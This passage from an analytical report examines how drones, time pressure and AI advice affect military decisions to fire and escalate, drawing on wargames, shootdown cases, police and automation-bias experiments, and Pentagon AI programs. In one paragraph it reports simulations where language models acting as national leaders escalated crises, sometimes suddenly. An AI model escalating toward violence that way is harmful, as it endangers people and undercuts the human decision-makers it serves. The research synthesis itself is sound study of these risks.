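Among officers, the pilot's death accounts for most of the difference in support for airstrikes. Only two more officers chose an airstrike when the pilot was rescued than when the aircraft was a drone. Lin-Greenberg concludes that people see drones and crewed aircraft as different kinds of thing, whether or not anyone dies. The public sample is much better evidence for this than the officer sample, because it is larger and support for an airstrike was twice as high after a rescue as after the loss of a drone. But respondents may have been reacting to an attack that could easily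 have killed someone.

### When the intruder is a drone

A second wargame in the dissertation, played by similar teams, is more relevant to how people use their time. In the scenario, an armed Katunian aircraft was 30 minutes from an airbase that American forces used. It had flown low over military posts and was not answering the radio. Three teams faced a crewed Su-25 attack jet, and four faced an attack drone.

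The teams facing the jet considered innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was defecting, lost or flying with a broken radio. All three sent fighters to identify the jet and gave it chances to leave. Most teams facing the drone assumed hostile intent sooner and skipped steps such as warning shots. Three of the four still sent fighters first. The fourth put its missile and gun crews on alert to shoot the drone down if it came near a base or a town, which one member called a "turkey shoot".

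The survey of 78 officers had a similar result. When the intruder was a drone, 20 of 39 officers would have shot it down, compared with 4 of 39 when it was a crewed jet posing the same threat.

Every team had the same amount of time, but the teams facing a drone did less checking. Like the crew of the German frigate that fired at an American Reaper drone in 2024, they had less to lose from a mistake. Some of the shortcuts were sensible, since a warning shot is of little use when no pilot is in the cockpit to see it. But a drone, like a jet, can stray because of a fault, and a crew that skips the checks won't know whether that has happened.

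### Turkey and Russia, 2015

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a Russian attack jet the following month. Russia denied losing the drone and did not visibly retaliate. After the jet's pilot died, Russian forces bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and hit a Turkish supply convoy. Russia also sent warships with long-range air defenses to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and stopped Russian tourists from traveling to Turkey.

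This comparison is better than most because both cases involve the same two countries, a few weeks apart. But the cases differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Russia could deny owning the drone, which is much harder when there is a body or a survivor. The jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down, so Moscow may have wanted to prevent a third. Russia insisted that the jet had never left Syrian airspace, which made the shootdown look like an ambush. Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, so some of those strikes might have happened anyway. It did not attack Turkey itself, even though a pilot had died.

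### The strike on Iran that President Trump called off

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved airstrikes on Iran and then canceled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would probably die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said that having someone aboard the drone would have made "a big, big difference."

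This is the clearest case of a leader saying that his decision changed because an aircraft had no one aboard. It also shows that having time doesn't guarantee early checks. Washington had most of a day to consider its response, but by Trump's account the most important question, how many people the strikes would kill, came up only at the very end.

Six months later, in December 2019, a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia. Two days later it bombed the militia's sites in Iraq and Syria. Within a week of the attack it had killed General Soleimani, which led to Iran's missile attack and the destruction of Flight 752. This case is comparable to the loss of the drone because the president and the rival were the same, and the death seems to have mattered a great deal. But the cases also differed in other ways. The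 rocket attack followed several others, protesters stormed the grounds of the US embassy in Baghdad after the bombing, and it was easier to bomb a militia than Iran's own territory.

Crewed losses do not always bring retaliation either. A death makes retaliation more likely, but fear of a wider war can still prevent it. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, and the United States mobilized a large force but never struck. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, "escalation" after most Cold War shootdowns of crewed American planes meant a strongly worded diplomatic message.

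### Reapers over the Black Sea and Yemen

In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States summoned Russia's ambassador, released video of the encounter and kept flying surveillance missions. The lack of a crew probably made it easier to respond with restraint, but American officials were also determined to avoid fighting a nuclear power over Ukraine, so they might have been cautious even if a pilot had been hurt.

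The Houthis in Yemen shot down many more Reapers, including seven, worth more than $200 million in total, in under six weeks in the spring of 2025. These losses are weak evidence about restraint, because the United States was already bombing the Houthis over their attacks on shipping, and no one can tell which strikes, if any, were retaliation for the drones. The losses do illustrate Lin-Greenberg's caveat that a state may tolerate losing one drone but respond more forcefully once repeated losses weaken its ability to operate.

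### More drones in the air and fewer crises

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) combines the wargames and surveys with a longer history of drone use and concludes that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts. Dizikes (2025) applies this to Russia and NATO in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article for MIT's news office. In 2025 Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

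The contrast closely matches the intruder wargame, but the drones and jets also behaved differently. In the largest incident, about 20 drones entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and some flew far inland, where they could have hit a town. The jets stayed over the Gulf of Finland for 12 minutes, and NATO pilots could fly alongside and see what they were doing. Both incidents led to formal consultations among the allies, and neither led to fighting between NATO and Russia. A crew does not always protect an intruding jet, as Turkey showed when it shot down a Russian one in 2015.

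### The moral hazard objection

People tend to take more risks when they don't bear all the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations for this reason. As in the earlier model of mistaken shootdowns, more incidents can raise the total risk even if each one is less risky.

For a survey experiment in 2016, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recruited 259 Americans and asked half about drones and half about crewed aircraft in a territorial dispute. Its report, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, gives the number who approved of each step. In the last step, "escalating" meant shooting down the rival's next military aircraft, whether or not it had a crew.

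| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of sending one's own, with a 50% risk of losing it | 42% | 52% |
| Approve of shooting down a rival's | 45% | 72% |
| Approve of escalating after losing one | 64% | 23% |
| Shootdowns per 100 chances to send an aircraft | 19 | 37 |
| Escalations per 100 chances | 12 | 9 |

The last two rows rely on two assumptions: that approval equals the chance that a government would act, which it doesn't, and that both countries think alike. Under these assumptions, drones nearly double the number of shootdowns but cut escalations by about 30 percent. That supports Lin-Greenberg, but not by a wide margin, because the reduction in escalations would disappear if having drones also led governments to send aircraft 1.4 times as often.

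The result may not hold everywhere. In a parallel sample of 263 people in India, the differences between drones and crewed aircraft were small and not statistically significant, both for shooting down an intruder and for escalating. Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a lost drone, which CNAS suggests may be explained by India's long experience of clashes with Pakistan. Respondents with military service were also more willing to escalate after a drone loss, so public opinion may not predict officers' decisions well.

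An earlier CNAS wargame provides more direct evidence of moral hazard. In October 2015, experts from the military, universities and other organizations played 12 scenarios in teams representing large states, a small state and an armed group. *Game of Drones* reports that state teams sent drones over rivals' territory and into conflicts where they might not have risked a pilot. They also shot down other teams' drones without hesitation. Teams with armed drones already overhead struck almost as soon as they had confirmed a target. These players were in no danger, and they used the drones' long flight time partly to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. But CNAS did not run the same scenarios without drones, so it relied partly on players' judgments about what they would otherwise have done.

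In a review of Lin-Greenberg's book, Alnajar objects that it never weighs "more frequent" against "less escalatory" to judge the effect on total violence. Alnajar also notes that the detailed case studies stop in May 2022, before most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities. This gap is serious because a drone that kills people in an apartment block removes the main reason for restraint. How a country reacts to losing a drone is weak evidence of how it reacts when drones attack it.

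One incident can also lead to another. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent crewed jets to attack the drone's control vehicle. Syrian air defenses shot down one of the jets. Its crew survived, but Israel retaliated, reportedly destroying more than half of Syria's air defenses. Someone who counted these incidents separately could record a drone loss that its owner ignored and a large retaliation for a crewed jet, and miss that the drone flight led to both.

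Schleusener, writing for the Center for International Policy, proposes making remote force politically harder to use. Congress would require public reports on certain uses of force and set a fixed deadline for them, and the military would reward officers who raise doubts and slow an operation when the risk to civilians is unclear. Schleusener treats patience as something institutions have to encourage, which fits the evidence from remote strikes.

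### When machines respond first

In all these cases, people decided how to respond after the loss. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, studied what happens when people hand part of that decision to machines. Its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

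Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. In effect, they gave up decision time so that the other side would believe the threat. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Similarly, players in the 2015 CNAS game thought that sending a drone could signal hesitation. A government that wants to look determined without risking its people may therefore be tempted to let its machines fire sooner.

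RAND's finding is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's, because his players always had a chance to decide before anyone struck back. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat comes under fire, and its software immediately sinks the ship that fired. The owner has lost at most a machine, but the rival has lost sailors, and its leaders are in the position of the teams that wanted to strike Katunia. Trump could cancel the strike on Iran ten minutes beforehand because the aircraft were waiting for his order. Still, RAND calls its work exploratory, and it draws on a single wargame. The game shows that fast systems can cause accidental escalation, but not how often they would or whether slower ones would have avoided it.

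More recent games have mostly tested what AI models choose to do, not how fast they do it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling more than 300 turns. Both sides chose their moves simultaneously each turn, so a model gained nothing by answering faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes two older sets of simulations, in which language models acting as national decision-makers tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those results are a reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but a model could escalate just as easily if it had an hour to decide. An experiment closer to Lin-Greenberg's would give identical teams the same crisis and vary only how quickly their machines return fire.

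Breaking Defense reports that experts at a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, considered new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels operating near China's. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them, because this would still reduce the risk of collisions and software-driven escalation. In the earlier arms race model, by contrast, the side that stays slow alone does worst. A rule that keeps a drone from ramming another vessel can help its owner even when the other side has no such rule, but a rule that makes a weapon wait before firing may not.

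## Experiments on time pressure, personal danger and machine advice

Lin-Greenberg's wargames provide little evidence about how personal danger or a deadline affects a decision, because neither differed between teams. Laboratory experiments can vary danger and deadlines separately, but their tasks are much simpler than running an air defense battery.

### Police officers and an opponent who shoots back

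The closest thing to a direct test of the claim about human risk comes from police research. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 officers respond to video of suspects who appeared suddenly. The officers were supposed to shoot suspects who had a gun and fired, but not those who had no gun and surrendered. Each officer took the test twice, once with a "shoot-back" cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at them and once with the cannon off.

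According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a blog summary of the paper, the officers had an average of 15 years' service, each faced 48 trials per condition, and the cannon, aimed at their legs, hit each of them five to seven times.

| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | About 12% | About 18% |
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 milliseconds | 467 milliseconds |

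Removing the danger cut wrongful shootings by about a third, even though the suspects behaved the same way. This is good evidence that people in danger fire too readily, but about two-thirds of the errors remained when the officers were safe.

The officers fired only 26 milliseconds sooner when the cannon was on, and the change in their expectations probably matters more than the change in speed. In both conditions, officers who shot a surrendering suspect fired about 100 milliseconds sooner than those who correctly shot an armed one. They seem to have fired before they could tell whether there was a gun. Eye tracking of 20 of the officers showed almost no change in where they looked. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see. This resembles the scenario fulfillment suspected aboard Vincennes.

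Some of this may be a reasonable response to danger. The similarly titled *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, an article on training police cadets where to look, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers with their guns already aimed took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits for the gun to move will therefore often fire second. Someone operating a robot could wait from a safe distance. In the earlier model, a higher L (the loss if a hostile contact strikes) also justifies firing on weaker evidence.

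Danger doesn't always have this effect outside the laboratory. The same article cites research on Norwegian police, who tended to hold fire in real confrontations until an attack had begun. Training can reduce some effects of danger. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested 27 officers against an opponent who sometimes shot back with colored soap cartridges. At first, being shot at made all the officers less accurate. After one group had trained under that threat, its accuracy no longer suffered. However, the experiment didn't test whether officers chose the right target.

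A plastic bullet in the leg is far less dangerous than a missile, and reading a radar display is a different task from looking at someone's hands. The cannon also threatened only the person holding the gun, so the result is most relevant to a crew defending itself. It doesn't show whether the officers would have fired as quickly if the cannon had been aimed at a colleague, which would be closer to the drone crew's situation at Uruzgan.

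### Speed, accuracy and bias

Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, review research that models a decision to shoot as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In these models, a person takes in unreliable information until the evidence reaches a threshold for either shooting or holding fire. Time pressure lowers the threshold, so the person decides faster but makes more mistakes.

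Suppose one glance at a contact gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and an operator goes with the majority of several glances. The operator will be wrong 30 percent of the time after one glance, 22 percent after three and 16 percent after five. But the error rate falls only if each glance provides new evidence. If all five glances are at the same symbol on a screen, and that symbol is wrong 30 percent of the time, the error rate stays at 30 percent.

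Danger or a strong expectation may instead move a person's starting point closer to "shoot", so that they need little evidence to decide to fire. The resulting errors tend to be fast, which fits the police experiment. More time helps a person who starts with an open mind and has seen too little evidence, but it helps much less if the person has effectively decided before looking.

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links correct decisions to efficient use of attention. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 percent. An extra second is more useful for looking at the hand than at the face, because only the hand shows whether there is a gun.

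### The Navy's research after Vincennes

The US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the Navy was also responding to the opposite mistake aboard USS Stark, whose captain did not fire at an approaching jet because he believed it was no threat. In an experiment that counted only wrongful shootdowns, a crew that never fired would get the best score.

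Hutchins and her colleagues explain why the available data often fit both a threat and an innocent aircraft. Crews generally did not treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and were more suspicious of one below 10,000. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, as Iran Air Flight 655 did when Vincennes fired at it. A full assessment needs about twelve kinds of information, and two or three are not enough. Changes in an aircraft's speed and altitude over time are more informative than a single reading, so waiting can provide new evidence in this setting.

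In the program's early simulator tests, experienced officers made many of the mistakes that investigators had suspected aboard Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so these errors can occur without fear for one's life. The scenarios were crowded, ambiguous and compressed in time, and those conditions may have been enough to cause the errors.

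Morrison and colleagues then tested a new display with eight expert teams. They focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who directs the fighting under the commanding officer. Each team went through two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added. The display showed a contact's past movements, marked whether it was climbing or descending, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. It also listed what the crew would have to assume for that assessment to be right.

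With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not by the end. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. Officers said the list of evidence helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to consult it.

These results are an encouraging sign that crews can use their time better, but the display's designers ran the test, only eight teams took part, and the published results don't include how often a team fired at a friendly or neutral aircraft. Every scenario was rushed, so the experiment compares two displays under time pressure and can't show the effect of time pressure itself.

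*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999), a later TADMUS paper, describes time pressure that came from the rules of engagement and had little to do with an opponent's speed. Crews in its scenarios had to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft could often be close enough to attack by then. Changing the rule would allow an earlier warning, but removing the crew would not.

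### Machine advice against the clock

The most useful study of AI advice and deadlines is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they matched an imaginary alien's symptoms to a medicine. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time.

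In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes each. Half the conditions included a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed. Some participants saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. "Overreliance" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the person's final answer.

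| Advice | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timer nearly halved the time people took and raised overreliance from 41 to 59 percent, but average accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points. Following the AI more closely led to more errors when it was wrong and prevented errors when it was right.

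An average like this could hide a serious problem in air defense. Suppose software mislabels one in every 100 friendly aircraft and operators accept bad labels at the rates in the table. They would then accept 41 wrong labels per 10,000 friendly aircraft without the timer and 59 with it. Overall accuracy would barely change, but 44 percent more friendly aircraft would be in danger. Operators might well accept a larger share of the wrong labels from software this reliable, because earlier research has found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate.

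The overreliance rates in the table include some people who would have chosen the same bad medicine by themselves, so they don't measure trust alone. But that doesn't easily explain why the rates depended on when the advice appeared. With the timer running, the rate was 59 percent for people who saw the advice immediately and 44 percent for people who answered before seeing it, who took 14 seconds longer. Without the timer, people who saw the advice immediately took 21 seconds longer and had a rate of 41 percent. In this experiment, having people answer first reduced overreliance about as much as removing the deadline.

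### Simulated drone strikes with no deadline

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, removed the deadline. They reminded 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online that mistakes could kill children, then had them complete a simple drone warfare simulation. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

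The robot admitted that it could be wrong, but the participants didn't know that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or hold fire when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |

Following the robot did harm because there were only two possible answers. When a random adviser disagrees with someone who is right 72 percent of the time, the adviser is right only about 28 percent of the time. The participants had no way of knowing this, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, so it was reasonable to listen to a second opinion. But it is troubling how often they trusted an adviser with no record of success over their own memory.

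Participants had unlimited time to think and were in no danger, so the result counts against the idea that either condition is enough to produce careful oversight. However, the symbol had disappeared, so extra time gave them nothing new to examine. In the model, q (the chance that waiting exposes a mistake) was close to zero. A drone crew that can zoom in or a radar operator who can make a phone call can use extra time to get new information.

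Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military target identification. Their volunteers were not soldiers, and the task was not particularly stressful. Participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way around, which suggests they took the possibility of killing seriously.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But these were participants' own accounts of their choices, and people may not notice how much advice influences them. Holbrook's team measured how often people changed their decisions. The tasks also differed, and many people who doubt a machine's moral judgment will still trust it to recognize a picture.

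### Identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defense. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own country's planes or an adversary's, based on features such as wing and tail shape. After a first answer, most participants received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers.

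People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The estimated rate rose from 20 percent for those with the least background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident about it.

Conclusions about time are harder to draw from this study. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and switching was 3 to 4 percentage points more common in the harder rounds. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase could come from the shorter deadline or the poorer picture. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would average 2.5, so accepting advice from a supposedly well-tested system isn't clearly automation bias.

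In the newest study covered here, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a more relevant sample. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as AI background.

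Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while the public made almost no distinction. The researchers think military education and AI training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. They were also mostly men, and took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become common.

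The study's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, looks less reliable. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and had AI advice in 44 percent of them, there were about 519 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The 45 percent figure therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting advice. This flaw matters less for the comparison between the groups on wrong advice, because it affects both groups' figures.

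All these experiments used scripted advice rather than a current AI system that can explain a label, answer questions or argue persuasively for a wrong label. The cadets were also years away from commanding a battery.

### Does extra time reduce automation bias?

Extra time sometimes reduces automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others in which people who had longer to decide relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's suggestion. They also cite work by Cao and others in which giving people less time to reconsider an answer usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they stuck with their first answer. In a third study, of clinical annotation, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong than on cases where it was right, but were still less accurate on them.

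An earlier experiment by Swaroop's team suggests that people may also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. The 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Once they had worked against the timer, they stayed almost as fast without it. A crew trained mainly on rapid missile drills might likewise hurry when it has a full minute to decide about a contact, as the Patriot crews may have done in 2003. Overreliance rose only slightly under time pressure in that experiment, from 51 to 56 percent, and the increase was not statistically significant.

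Extra time is more likely to help if people form their own view before they see the machine's. On hard puzzles under time pressure, Swaroop's team found that the participants most prone to overreliance scored 70 percent when they saw the advice after they had formed their own view, and 55 percent when they saw it first. Participants less prone to overreliance gained little from the delay. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a compulsory pause would help some operators and only slow others down.

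Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before the AI's recommendation appears. In air defense, software could hide the AI's label for a few seconds while the operator checks the contact's speed, altitude and IFF reply. Thinking first added 14 seconds in the puzzle experiment, which a crew with 60 seconds to decide would have time for, but a crew with 10 would not. A pause after the label appears would be easier to add but probably less useful, because the operator could simply wait for it to end without checking the data.

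### An experiment that would vary both

None of these studies varied personal danger and time pressure together. The police experiment changed the danger, the puzzle experiments changed the deadline, and TADMUS changed the display. So they can't show whether safe people make better use of a long deadline than people in danger do, which is the central disagreement between the two claims.

A better experiment would give trained air defense operators either 15 or 60 seconds to decide on each contact. Software would sometimes label a friendly aircraft as a missile. Operators could repeat an IFF query, call air traffic control or consult another radar, and each check would take several seconds but provide real information. A missile that got through would always cost the operator the same amount of money. In half the trials it would also set off a cannon like the one in the police study, so the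 two halves would differ only in danger.

The researchers would record wrongful shots, missed missiles, the time operators took and the checks they made. Without recording the checks, they couldn't distinguish a careful operator from a hesitant one.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Safe operators make more checks and fewer wrongful shots at both deadlines | Removing danger helps even under time pressure |
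| Safe operators do better only with 60 seconds | Competition on speed can cancel the benefit of safety |
| Everyone does better with 60 seconds, safe or not | The deadline matters more than the danger |
| Safe operators take longer but accept as many wrong labels | Safety makes approval slower without improving oversight |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose danger raises the rate of wrongful shots from 12 to 18 percent at the short deadline but leaves it at 12 percent at the long one. If every decision were independent, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,000 friendly contacts in each of the four combinations. Sixty operators could provide these if each judged 17 friendly contacts per combination, or 68 in total. If four in five contacts were friendly, each operator would judge 85 contacts in all, which would take less than an hour.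 Most contacts should be friendly, because operators who saw mainly missiles would learn to expect them.

Two additions would help the experiment address the disagreement more directly. In one, the cannon would point at a partner in the next room, to test whether operators are as hasty when someone else is in danger. In the other, two teams would compete for a reward for clearing their screen first. This would test whether safe operators with plenty of time choose to hurry, which a deadline can't do because it only tests how people act when they have little time.

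## How armed forces use the time that AI saves

Nobody has tested whether operators who are out of danger and have plenty of time choose to hurry, but armed forces that use AI to find targets face that choice daily. If software cuts an hour of analysis to a minute, commanders can use the other 59 minutes to check the target or ask for more targets. The published evidence from 2023 to 2026 mostly shows them asking for more targets. The clearest examples of added checks come from the US military's response to a strike on a school.

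### What "speed wins" means

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which had started calling itself the Department of War a few months earlier. In it, the Department of War (2026) says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The passage is about how quickly the department adopts AI, not how quickly it shoots. It tells officials to measure "cycle time and adoption rates", and nearby passages call for new AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. The memo doesn't define "alignment", which in AI research usually means how well a system does what people intend.

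In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, also reads the strategy as an order to adopt AI at wartime speed. Courtney points out that the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to approve software for its networks, so the 30-day target is very ambitious.

However, adopting AI and deciding to fire are not fully separate. One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy requires "operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven, and for Agent Network a shorter cycle could easily mean a faster strike. The public text sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and doesn't require a count of mistaken strikes, though the classified annexes might.

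Rapid adoption can also weaken oversight even if decisions take as long as before. Suppose staff need three months with a model to learn where it tends to go wrong. If a new model arrives every month, they will always be working with one they don't know well.

Later American policy has pushed mostly in the same direction. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, a formal long-term program, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The order to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons followed in June. Congress, however, had asked for more caution in the defense act of December 2025, which required a team to be set up by June 2026 to develop standards for testing AI models and using them ethically.

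Chinese official statements are harder to compare because China aimed them at different audiences. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and some Chinese military writers expect battles to become too fast for human thought. But in a 2021 position paper for UN weapons talks, China urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain's 2025 defense review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons. Statements like these can add to the speed race modeled earlier, because each government can cite its rivals' plans, but they don't show how long anyone spends reviewing a target.

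### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) that compared human staff with AI tools. In the second, DASH 2, participants planned strikes using a given set of targets, aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense reported the times that a general gave at a conference. The other figures come from two official Air Force releases, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

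| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human planning time | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| AI planning time | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under 1 minute |
| Human plans judged valid | No percentage given | 48% |
| AI plans judged valid | "On par" with humans overall; 70% in one case | Up to 97% |

The Air Force scored these results itself. Breaking Defense reports that the service evaluated the DASH 3 plans, and Air University says that its 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators in DASH 2. The comparison also favors the machines, because it sets the best AI tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for typical human performance. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that the general was more cautious than his service's press release. He warned that some of the AI plans in DASH 2 would not have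 worked.

Even so, the speed advantage is too large to dismiss. In DASH 2 it saved almost 16 minutes, enough for a commander to examine each of the ten AI plans for about 95 seconds. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander reading all 300 in the time saved would have about 3 seconds for each. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, welcomed this output because it would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once.

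DASH shows that AI can improve the quality of plans as well as their number. At the DASH 3 rates, ten plans from the best tool would include 0.3 invalid ones on average, while three human plans would include about 1.6. However, a plan can be valid even if its target is the wrong one. The DASH 2 organizers supplied the targets, so the experiment did not test target selection, where mistakes matter most to civilians.

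### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software recognize objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, also combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies potential targets. Staff can then plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

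The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the early work with the software, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, describes how the corps adapted it. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study as saying the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

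If 20 people handled 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Many of these would be smaller than a decision to strike, such as matching a weapon to a target. With the same software and 200 people, still a tenth of the 2003 staff, the corps could have given each decision 12 minutes. The comparison with 2003 measures staff and output, not whether the smaller team picked more wrong targets.

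Early versions of Maven needed checking. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are too old to describe the current software, but they show that the military valued Maven's speed before the software was as accurate as people.

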